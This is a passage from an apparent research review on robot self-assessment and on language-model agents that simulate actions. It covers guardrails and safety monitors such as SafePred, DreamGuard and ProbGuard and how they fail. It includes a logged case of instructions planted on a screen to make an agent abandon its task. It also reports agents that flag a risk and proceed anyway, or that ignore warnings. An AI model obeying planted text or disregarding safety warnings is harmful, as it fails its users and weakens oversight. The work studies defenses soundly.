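The robot with the damaged wheel was in a situation unlike anything in its records, and it was still confident. In a follow-up, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second-level assessment, which estimates whether the robot's prediction is right. They first turn the original probability into a plain prediction: success if it is above 50%, and failure otherwise. A random forest, which is a model that combines many decision trees, then estimates the chance that this prediction is correct. It uses four inputs:

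- the average distance between the current checker readings and their nearest neighbours in the training data
- the probability that the robot gave to the outcome it predicted
- the time already spent, as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed.

The table gives their results for the navigation task and the Sawyer arm. To measure calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten bands by probability, compared the average prediction in each band with what happened, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. Platt calibration is a standard way of adjusting probabilities using a record of past outcomes.

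| | Navigation: AUROC | Navigation: calibration error | Sawyer: AUROC | Sawyer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original estimate, more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Original estimate, Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Cao and colleagues present the jump from 0.774 to 0.948 for the Sawyer arm as a large improvement, but the two figures measure different things. The original estimate's AUROC, 0.774, measures how well it ranks successes above failures. The second-level AUROC, 0.948, measures how well the new model ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. So the arm got good at recognising when its predictions were unreliable, which is useful, but the figures don't show that it got better at predicting which runs would succeed.

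A fairer comparison would convert the second-level model's output into a chance of success. If the robot predicts success and the second-level model gives that prediction a 30% chance of being correct, the chance of success is 30%. If the robot had predicted failure, the chance of success would be 70%. Cao and colleagues could have scored these chances against the real outcomes, but they leave combining the two levels to future work. The test samples are also moments within runs, and the Sawyer samples appear to come from only about 60 runs, so the thousands of samples provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

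The benefit is probably smaller before a task starts, because the time spent and the share completed are both zero and only the distance and the original probability are informative. A model trained on those two inputs had an AUROC of 0.781 for navigation and 0.759 for the Sawyer arm. Those figures cover all stages of the runs, so the AUROC at the start could be different.

### Two ways to plan around an assumption

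Once a robot has identified an assumption, it can also use it in planning. A conventional planner only chooses actions whose preconditions hold. Pellier and Fiorino (2004), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, point out that such a planner fails at a locked door if it has no key, even if it could do everything needed on the other side. Their planner assumes the key is available and continues, producing a list of actions, each paired with whatever it had to assume. For the storeroom, "open the door" would be paired with "a key is available", and the other steps would have no assumptions. Finding the key then becomes a separate goal, which the robot can pass to a porter.

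Their planner treats unknown facts differently from facts known to be false. This difference would matter to the nurse, who would know to check the door if told "I'm assuming the door is unlocked", and would know that help is needed if told "the door is locked, and my plan works only if somebody opens it." The planner can also assume that an unmet numerical requirement will be met. In one of their examples, a taxi needs ten units of fuel and has five, so the plan relies on another agent to supply the rest.

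A planner that could assume any fact could find a plan for almost any goal, so Pellier and Fiorino impose two restrictions. The planner may assume only the kinds of facts that the designers have marked as open to assumption, and it looks for the plan with the fewest assumptions. The number of assumptions is a crude guide to a plan's safety, because the planner has no probabilities. It would choose a plan with one assumption that has a 30% chance of being true over a plan with two assumptions that each have a 95% chance, although those two would both hold about 90% of the time if they are independent.

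In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins (1996) instead describe a planner, Cassandra, that prepares for the assumption being false by writing a separate branch of the plan for each possible outcome. In one example, a driver going to Evanston, near Chicago, takes Western Avenue, or Ashland if Western is blocked. The driver can't choose until they know whether Western is blocked, so Cassandra adds an explicit decision step with that knowledge as a precondition. It then plans to meet this precondition as it would any other, by sending the driver to a junction from which they can see the traffic.

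For the storeroom, the robot would plan to drive to the door and try the handle, then go in if the door opens and otherwise go to the storeroom on the floor below. If the detour works 70% of the time, the overall chance of success rises from 60% to 77.5% (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70). The robot can now report that a locked door would delay the nurse by several minutes instead of causing the task to fail, as it would have before.

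The better approach depends on who can do something about the door. A contingency plan works if the robot can find out the door's state in time and has somewhere else to go, while an assumption-based plan works if somebody else can make the assumption true.

Pryor and Collins describe Cassandra's limits. It uses no probabilities and can't determine whether an outcome is likely enough to be worth planning for. The number of branches in a plan can also grow quickly. For example, a package in one of two places and a choice between two cars may require four branches. Cassandra also assumes that its model includes every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome, and that only the agent's own actions change the world. Its plan would therefore have no branch for a caretaker locking the door while the robot is inside.

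### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

All these methods depend on somebody having thought of the assumption. For example, Frasca and Scheutz mention the FetchIt trial's still surroundings, good lighting and known objects in their paper, but the robot's report does not include them. If someone had dimmed the lights before asking the robot for an estimate, it would presumably have given the same one, because its figures came from practice in good light.

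Designers can often fix this once they notice it. Cao and colleagues gave the Sawyer arm checkers for brightness, unexpected movement and foreign objects, which cover many of the same conditions. They knew the arm also relied on a correctly calibrated camera, but they didn't write a checker for calibration because it was too hard to test during a run. A robot can at least report an assumption like this one, but not one that its designers never put into the system, such as the missing rule about collisions on the grid.

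Cao and colleagues concede that listing every assumption may be impossible, and even a partial list takes considerable work. The navigation robot's decision-making programs took about 1,100 lines of code, and the code for assessing those programs took more than 2,700. Fewer checkers may be enough, since one fault often sets off several of them. In the navigation task, the checkers for the sensors alone did nearly as well as the full set. Some overlap is useful, though. When the light changed slightly during one Sawyer run, the brightness checker raised an alarm, but other checkers showed that all the blocks were still visible, and the robot correctly went on predicting success.

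A robot can also estimate how often conditions missing from its list cause failures, even if it can't identify them. Suppose it predicted 80% success for 100 errands, and every listed assumption held, but only 70 succeeded. If the 80% was otherwise right, some unlisted condition is ruining about one in eight of the errands that would otherwise have succeeded. The sampling error on 100 errands is around 5 percentage points, so the gap could be partly luck, but it's a good reason to look for a cause. In the meantime, the robot should report 70%.

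Distance from past experience, as used in the second-level assessment, is a limited safeguard because it can flag an unfamiliar situation only if some checker's readings change. When the person kept moving the blocks away from the Sawyer arm, the alignment checkers detected no problem, so their readings would probably have been close to past ones.

### Language-model agents and their assumptions

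A language model can list assumptions that no designer wrote down when asked, but getting an agent to act on the list is harder. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) summarises research by others which found that models often flag an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answer as if it weren't there, and that agents that name a risk often go ahead anyway. Agents also act on claims in a file or a log without checking whether those claims are still true.

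A user who writes "send another reminder" assumes that somebody has already sent one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* cites a result that models made fewer unjustified tool calls when the user stated this kind of assumption outright. Two of the three models also made fewer justified calls, so some of the improvement may have come from general caution.

An agent can also start treating its assumptions as facts as it works. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, has reviewers look for places in the log where an agent guessed something, often after a tool had failed, and then treated the guess as established. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a more preventive approach, a program that records which assumptions each decision in a conversation depends on. In one scenario, a team chooses software for shared editing on the assumption that its documents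 will stay short. If the documents get longer, the program can pick out just the decisions that need another look. Its developers validated it on two scenarios they wrote themselves, so it's unclear how well it would work in a real conversation.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent check its assumptions before acting by looking for evidence against the action. An agent about to email a price list, for instance, could confirm that the file exists, but it would learn more by searching for a newer version. The agent writes down its possible objections before it gathers any evidence, so that what it finds can't influence which objections it tests.

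In *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), an agent keeps beliefs about its environment, including where objects are and whether doors are open. At each step, it either works on its task or checks one belief. Some beliefs go out of date because of the agent's own actions, while others, such as those about doors, can go out of date without the agent doing anything. The number of steps is limited, so an agent that checks every belief may run out of steps before it finishes the task.

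Developers can also write the conditions down formally, as robot programmers do. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to state what must be true before and after each step of an agent's work. Proofs or external tools could check 1,302 of 1,460 such conditions (89%). The other 158 needed a language model's judgement, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a software fix was complete. Before the agent runs, the system assumes that each step will achieve its stated result if its preconditions hold. It can therefore show that the steps fit together, but not that the model will carry them out correctly.

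Automatic checks work best on narrow questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a checker that examines shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to control a computer, before they run. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. Checking only a command's grammar and whether the program exists caught half of all the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the check on a command's options, which is only as complete as each program's help text. A valid command can still delete the wrong folder, and to catch that, the agent has to predict what the command will do.

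## How do language-model agents simulate an action before taking it?

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a Python project that needs a different version of the language. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which is a separate Python installation for one project, so the agent may change the version that the whole computer uses. The project then runs, but the package manager and other services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system. A check on the command alone would probably approve it, because it fixes the immediate problem. A predictive guardrail would also have to predict the state of the computer afterwards.

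### Propose, predict, score

Most agents that look ahead use the same loop, which Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, set out formally:

1. The agent proposes several candidate actions, based on its goal, the current screen and what it has done so far.
2. A world model predicts what each action would lead to. It may continue for several steps, making up the later actions as well as their results.
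3. A judge, often the same language model, scores each imagined sequence.
4. The agent executes the action with the best score, looks at the real result and starts again. A safety system may instead reject every candidate and ask for new ones.

In symbols, the agent chooses a* = argmax R(τ(a), g), where τ(a) is the imagined sequence that starts with action a, g is the goal and R is the score.

For the Python project, the loop might produce this (the scores are invented):

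| Candidate action | Predicted next | Predicted later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the computer's Python version | The project runs | The package manager and other services break | 0.1 |
| Create a virtual environment | A new folder appears | The project runs and nothing else changes | 0.9 |
| Delete the version requirement | The installation finishes | The project crashes when it needs a missing feature | 0.4 |

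If the world model predicted only the next step, changing the computer's version would look best, since it gets the project running at once. The loop also depends on which actions the agent proposes. If it never proposes a virtual environment, the best it can do is 0.4.

### Where the predictions come from

Some agents use a language model as their world model, the part that predicts what an action would do. WebDreamer, an early system for web agents, prompts a language model to describe what a click would do and suggest a likely next action, then repeats these steps. Another language-model call then scores the result. SimuRA, which Chen and colleagues cite in *SafePred*, also uses a language model as its world model. Such a model is trained on text about many websites, so it can predict what an "add to basket" button usually does. It can't predict that a particular shop has moved the button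 or what an unopened file contains.

R-WoM looks up tutorials for the software and gives them to a language model that serves as the world model. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, an agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. Without a tutorial, the agent loses the cursor position and gets stuck, but with one, it uses the "Insert Image" command and the cursor stays in place. A tutorial can correct the model's errors about how the program works, but it doesn't show whether the screenshot is on this particular desktop.

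R-WoM simulates all the steps in one long piece of reasoning instead of alternating between calls. It ranks the candidates against each other because scoring them separately often misses small differences.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict the risk of a proposed action. The network keeps a numerical summary of the run so far, predicts how the action would change that summary, and gives two risk scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and then creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine, but together they leak the file. The network can recognise sequences that resemble those in its training data. However, it doesn't describe the predicted future in words, and its output doesn't identify which file would leak,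 so a person has little to check.

An agent can also do a dry run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It copies the project and the Python installation there, changes the version and tests whether the package manager still works, so it observes the result instead of guessing it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, likewise favours executable code over free-form prediction where the rules are precise, because running code enforces them.

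A dry run in a sandbox can reveal a problem only if the sandbox copies the affected part of the real system and someone tests that part. If the service that would break exists only on the real computer, the sandbox will show no problem. Emails, payments and requests to other companies' systems need stand-ins, whose replies are themselves predictions of what would really happen. A five-minute dry run also can't show that an auditor will need the deleted logs next year.

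### Why errors accumulate

When a simulated run has several steps, the world model uses each predicted state as the starting point for its next prediction. If it predicts a menu that doesn't exist, it may then predict the results of clicking on three items in that menu.

Li and colleagues report that models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments, such as the simulated household ALFWorld. If the errors were independent, a 20-step prediction would be entirely correct about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a 50-step prediction about 61% of the time. Actual errors are not independent, and some don't matter to the outcome, so these figures are only a rough guide.

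Web pages are harder to predict because they are long and each click changes only a small part, so many world models predict only the change. The survey reports that in WebDreamer, short descriptions of changes were competitive with full page code for choosing between actions at short range, but deteriorated fastest as the lookahead grew.

Mei and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given a state and an action, the models picked the true next state out of two options in 77% to 86% of 100 cases. When they had to write a complete procedure for a task, 50% to 65% of their procedures agreed with the reference. With retrieved tutorials, 85% to 95% did.

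Mei and colleagues take this to mean that the models predict well at short range and plan poorly at long range, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Guessing would score 50% on a choice between two states and close to zero on writing a procedure. The reference procedures also came from tutorials, so the models given retrieved tutorials could consult the same kind of source the answers came from.

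More direct evidence comes from tests that varied the lookahead from one step to four while agents did whole tasks. WebDreamer's success rate stopped improving after two steps and then declined, while R-WoM's improved until about three steps and then fell. So looking further ahead isn't always better, even without counting the time it takes.

Their main comparison used 87 tasks from OSWorld, a test of desktop software, and 113 from WebArena, a test of websites. They chose tasks for which tutorials existed. These are the success rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged over three runs:

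| Method | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials without simulation | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| WebDreamer | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| R-WoM | 38.5% | 34.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of 23.4% is R-WoM's relative gain over WebDreamer on OSWorld, or 7.3 percentage points in absolute terms. On WebArena, tutorials alone beat WebDreamer, and adding simulation to them improved the result by less than two points. Mei and colleagues also tested OSWorld tasks that had no ready-made tutorials, using about 1,300 tutorials they generated from recordings of other tasks. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, R-WoM succeeded on 49.3% of these tasks, WebDreamer on 46.4%, and the agent without simulation on 45.8%. With two older models, WebDreamer did slightly worse than no simulation.

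### A simulator that names the fault

Predicting an action's result is much easier when the environment's rules are written down. In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an online society in which tens of thousands of language-model agents study, work, make goods and trade. Before an agent carries out a plan, a simulator applies the platform's rules to each action in turn and stops at the first one that would fail. For example, if an agent would run out of energy halfway through a shift, the simulator can insert a sleep before the shift.

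Each kind of failure has its own first repair, and a condition for giving up on small repairs and making a new plan:

| Failure signal | Example | First repair | When to replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource shortfall | Missing materials or money | Get the missing item another way, or apply a simple fix such as buying less | It repeatedly fails to get the item |
| Physical limit | Too little energy to work | Add food, sleep or medical care | Recovery blocks the goal or keeps recurring |
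| Not eligible | Too little education for a job | Study, or choose a task within reach | The goal needs a level the agent can't reach |
| Logical inconsistency | Steps in an order the recipe doesn't allow | Reorder or replace them | The plan remains inconsistent |
| Changed environment | A price moves before the purchase | Adjust the plan using recent experience | The goal's priority or the strategy no longer makes sense |

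This is more useful than a bare "unsafe" or "will fail" because it identifies where the plan fails and what to try. It resembles Frasca and Scheutz's robot simulation, but it doesn't draw outcomes at random, so it doesn't estimate the probability of success.

The simulator also holds the shared world fixed. In Fan and colleagues' formulation, each step updates the agent's own state but uses the market as it stood when the simulation began. Thousands of other agents are trading in the meantime, so a plan can pass the simulation and then fail a minute later because the agent doesn't have enough money.

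Fan and colleagues' main result is a gain of 14.51 in agents' education scores, from an experiment with 80 agents per version. They credit the gain to splitting large goals into parallel branches. Their evidence for the simulator is an audit of 10,149 episodes, which they say links the simulator to repairs that preserve the agent's original intention.

### From prediction to warning in SafePred

SafePred simulates a proposed action and checks it against safety rules. Its world model is a language model that receives the current screen, the proposed action, the user's goal, the plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of rules. It predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then lists any rules the action would break. A formula converts the broken rules into a risk score.

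If the score is below a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, SafePred adds a warning to the agent's instructions that explains the predicted harm and suggests an alternative. It also has the agent revise its whole plan so that the next proposal doesn't repeat the mistake. The agent can try again a limited number of times. The published algorithm doesn't cover what happens when the attempts run out, though stopping and asking the user would be an obvious choice.

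In one logged case, a user wanted lines 2 to 10 of a program indented. The screen contained planted text with an instruction to stop work immediately, and the agent was about to give up. SafePred predicted that giving up would leave the screen unchanged and the task unfinished. It reported two broken rules, one against following planted instructions and one against actions that don't serve the user's goal, with a risk score of 0.8. It warned the agent to ignore the text, select the lines and press Tab.

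In SafePred, Chen and colleagues ask for a direct judgement of an action's long-term effect instead of simulating the distant future step by step, because they consider long simulated runs too unreliable. This avoids accumulating errors but leaves no intermediate steps for a person to check.

SafePred's tests used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They included 100 desktop tasks from two categories of the OS-Harm safety test, one on planted instructions and one on the agent's own misbehaviour. With SafePred, the share of these tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, rule-following rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. The agent used nearly twice as much text per task on OS-Harm and took about three times as long.

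There is much less evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm. Of the 100 OS-Harm tasks, 44 involved long-term risks, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these 44 tasks with SafePred, but it gives the same figure for all 100. Subtracting the 24 short-term tasks the agent completed from the total of 35 leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 without a guardrail. In outside tests, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predictions doesn't steadily improve safety.

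### Computing the chance of an unsafe state

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system first called Pro2Guard, calculate a probability by counting what an agent has done before. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination is a state. The designer then records the agent doing the task many times and estimates the chance of moving from state *i* to state *j*:

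P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from *i*, and kᵢ is the number of different moves possible from *i*. The added 1 stops a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet. If the agent has never made a particular move in 30 chances, and three moves are possible, the estimate is 1/33, or about 3%. The FetchIt robot's simulation didn't include this correction.

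Suppose the estimates for cooking, with invented numbers, are:

- In the kitchen with the stove on, the agent has a 50% chance of staying there, a 10% chance of leaving and a 40% chance of finishing and turning the stove off.
- Away with the stove on, it has a 40% chance of staying away, a 50% chance of returning and a 10% chance of passing the ten-minute limit, which is the unsafe state.

Let *k* be the chance of eventually reaching the unsafe state from the kitchen, and *w* the chance from elsewhere. Then:

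k = 0.5k + 0.1w, which gives k = 0.2w

w = 0.4w + 0.5k + 0.1, which gives w = 0.20 and k = 0.04

The agent therefore has a 96% chance of staying safe while it is in the kitchen and an 80% chance once it leaves. If the designer sets the threshold at 90%, ProbGuard does nothing while the agent cooks and intervenes when it leaves. ProbGuard can stop the agent, or add a warning to its instructions so that the agent goes back and turns off the stove.

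The calculation assumes that the future depends only on the current state, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. These three facts don't distinguish an agent that left one minute ago from one that left nine minutes ago. A designer could add more facts about time, but this would create more states and require more recordings. The algorithm also doesn't use the action the agent proposes. It predicts how the agent usually continues from its current state, so it can't compare turning off the stove with answering the door.

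Wang and colleagues tested it on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recordings per task. Without monitoring, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. At a threshold of 90%, warnings cut unsafe runs to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead of issuing a warning cut unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. They calculated that they would have needed at least 185 recordings, and often many more, to be 95% sure that an estimate was within 10 percentage points of the true value.

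In another test, on a simulated self-driving car, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30% and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, although one warning came only a hundredth of a second ahead. The longest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 70%, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe test run.

### Setting a threshold from safe runs

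DreamGuard sets its risk threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate, α. It takes the highest combined risk score from each of *n* runs known to be safe and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 safe runs and an acceptable rate of 5%, this is the 95th score. DreamGuard puts an action on hold if its combined score reaches the threshold, and blocks it if its score for immediate danger reaches a stricter threshold.

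A threshold controls false alarms only if new runs resemble the runs used to set it. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a test in which risks build up over several steps. On held-out SafetyDrift runs, it flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. One false alarm in 27 safe runs would give that 3.7%, so the test was probably small. On three other tests, with the same thresholds, DreamGuard flagged 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, and its false-alarm rates were 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4%. In live use with a GPT-5.1 agent, its safety rate was 72.9%, and it preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness.

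Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. In the same four tests, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check and flagged only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs. SafePred's own 99% figure is the share of all tasks in which the agent followed the rules, so it doesn't directly contradict these results. With no guardrail, the agent scored 87% on that measure.

### Scores, verdicts and probabilities

The outputs of these systems look similar but mean different things:

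| Method | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer | A score for each action | This website works like others |
| R-WoM | A ranking of actions | The tutorial matches the software |
| SafePred | A risk score, broken rules and an explanation | The rules cover the possible harm |
| DreamGuard | Pass, hold or block, based on risk scores | New runs resemble the training runs |
| ProbGuard | A probability of staying safe | The current state contains everything relevant |
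| AIvilization | The first failed step and its type | The shared world stays as it is |
| Dry run | The observed result in a copy | The copy matches the real environment |

Only ProbGuard is designed to give the probability of a defined event. A SafePred score of 0.8 measures severity, and nothing suggests that 80% of actions with that score cause harm. DreamGuard's score for growing danger is trained on labels that get smaller the more steps remain before the harm, so it partly measures how close the harm is. DreamGuard then combines that score with its score for immediate danger as if they were independent evidence, although both come from the same prediction.

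None of the systems automatically reports its main assumption with each result. SafePred comes closest, because its written explanation can include the predicted outcome. ProbGuard's warning includes the rule, the current state and the risky move, but not the fact that the estimate is based on 30 recordings or that it ignores how long the agent has been away.

ProbGuard's probability also wouldn't be enough to answer the nurse's question about the dressings, because an agent that does nothing can have a 100% chance of staying safe and no chance of finishing the errand. A ranking always puts something first, so R-WoM would pick a candidate even if every one of them would break the computer. The agent would need a separate estimate of success to decide to refuse.

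## Do simulated consequences lead to safer decisions?

Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names. A simulation can fail to prevent this in three ways: the agent doesn't run it, it doesn't predict that the names will become public, or it predicts this and the agent publishes the names anyway.

A made-up example shows how these failures combine. Suppose the agent consults the simulation before 40% of its dangerous actions, the simulation detects 60% of the dangers, and the agent corrects itself after half of the accurate warnings. It then avoids 12% of the dangers (0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50). A perfect simulation would raise this only to 20%, while making the agent consult the existing one every time would raise it to 30%. Consulting it every time and blocking every action it flags would raise the figure to 60%, but would also block any safe actions flagged by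 mistake.

A test that measures only how often an agent behaves safely can't show which failure occurred. Two research groups have examined the steps between simulation and decision, one by giving agents an error-free simulator and the other by varying how much the predictions influence the decision.

### Agents with an exact simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find objects in a simulated home, move blocks with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A model could try up to three moves in a simulator, look at pictures of the result and then decide what to do for real. For these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment itself,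 so inaccurate predictions can't explain the models' failures.

Each model did the tasks without knowing about the simulator, then with the option of using it, and then with instructions to use it before every real action. These are the results over all four tasks:

| Model | Episodes in which it used the optional simulator | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
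| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Six of the nine models did worse with optional access to a simulator than without it, one did the same, and two improved by a point or two. When simulation was compulsory, all nine did 9 to 25 points worse than without a simulator.

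Most of the models often didn't use the simulator, but using it more did not guarantee better results. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every episode, and its score fell by 8 points. Qian and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it when it was optional, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than a point.

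The results for compulsory simulation make simulation look worse than it is. Every episode had a limit of 15 turns, and the published algorithm counts a simulation as a turn, so an agent that simulates before each real action has at most seven turns for real actions. GPT-4o-mini spent an average of 12.3 of its 14.4 turns on simulation, which left about two for the task. GPT-5 needed few turns on the frozen lake, and its success rate there rose from 77% without the simulator to 91% with compulsory simulation. That comparison covers only 64 episodes, but it suggests that simulation can help an agent that has enough turns.

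The instructions also described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", even though it was exact in these tasks, so a model that discounted a simulated result was partly following them.

### What went wrong with the simulations

Qian and colleagues compared each episode with and without access to the simulator. They counted the simulator as helping when only the run with access succeeded, and as hurting when only the run without access did. Chance accounts for much of these counts. In the simulated home, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 episodes, yet the simulator was counted as helping in 15.3% of episodes and hurting in 15.7%. Nearly all of those differences must have come from random variation or from the longer instructions.

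To explain the differences, they read 60 cases by hand, drew up eight reasons for success and eight for failure, and had GPT-4o label all the cases. GPT-4o picked the same main reason as the human readers in 49 of the 60. They sort the failures into three groups:

- *Asking badly.* The agent simulates when it doesn't need to, fails to when it should, or makes a vague request.
- *Misreading the result.* The agent draws the wrong conclusion from what the simulator shows.
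- *Not turning the result into progress.* The agent repeats the same moves or keeps revising its plan.

Lack of progress was the main problem in the interactive tasks. In the picture questions, a vague request often produced an ambiguous video, which misled the model. GPT-4o's labels probably assign causes to some differences that were due to chance, so the groups are more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often it does.

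Qian and colleagues also observe that agents tend to use a simulator to confirm a single guess. They suggest that agents simulate several rival plans and compare the results. The guardrails that rank candidate actions already do this, but an agent left to choose its own simulations usually doesn't.

### Advice compared with blocking

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues used newer models and measured safety as well as success. Their digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, where agents carry out office-style work under rules about which tools, files and information they may use. Their household tasks came from IS-Bench, where an agent might have to clean an electric fan without getting a shock. The same model normally both chose the actions and predicted their consequences.

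The comparison covered three arrangements. In the first, the agent received no outside prediction. In the advisory arrangement, it could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the blocking arrangement, the system checked each eligible action before execution, rejected any that it predicted to be too risky, and asked the agent for another.

Each cell below gives the results with no prediction, with advice and with blocking, in that order. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figures are percentages of tasks.

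| Model | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed | Household: completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
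| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

On the digital tasks, blocking gave every model its best safety score. On average, it raised safety by 6.7 points and lowered completion by 3.6 points. Advice made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. On the household tasks, blocking clearly helped only Gemini.

GPT-5.6-Terra's household results show how much of this could be noise. It never asked for a prediction in the advisory arrangement, but its rate of confirmed safe success was still 5.5 points lower than in the no-prediction arrangement, so a change of that size can evidently happen without a prediction. The digital scores vary less, but three sets of runs in which Qwen3.5-27B had no prediction still gave safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's digital gain of 2.7 points could therefore also be partly luck.

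The agents asked for advice about as rarely as the older models had used the exact simulator. They requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs on the digital tasks and in at most 16% on the household tasks. On the digital tasks, they changed the action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. A changed action is therefore poor evidence that an agent understood the warning.

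### What the checking costs

Language models charge for and process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These are the average numbers that Zhao and colleagues recorded per task:

| Arrangement | Digital tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Advice | 288,096 | 45,675 |
| Blocking | 850,448 | 140,806 |

Blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Each check repeats much of the history and the rules, and a rejected action leads to a new proposal and another check. Advice used almost no extra tokens on the household tasks, mainly because the agents hardly ever requested it.

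Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on what a violation would do. Using an extra 700,000 tokens might be reasonable before an agent files a legal document, but wasteful when it sorts a folder it can easily restore. The blocking arrangement doesn't distinguish between such cases among the actions it checks.

### Predicting risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately from the decisions. They showed a model recorded runs up to a proposed action and asked whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The questions covered up to six actions on the digital tasks, including the proposed one, and three on the household tasks.

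They measured both accuracy and risk recall, which is the share of actual risks that a model flags. Accuracy alone can be misleading because most actions are safe. If 10 out of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels all 100 safe is 90% accurate but has a risk recall of zero.

Several models had good accuracy throughout, but their recall dropped sharply after the first action. They also became worse at naming the rule that the agent would break. The decline wasn't steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, held its recall fairly well when it judged the later action directly. Giving the models the full rules for the task could improve recall, so they missed some risks because they lacked information about what counts as a violation.

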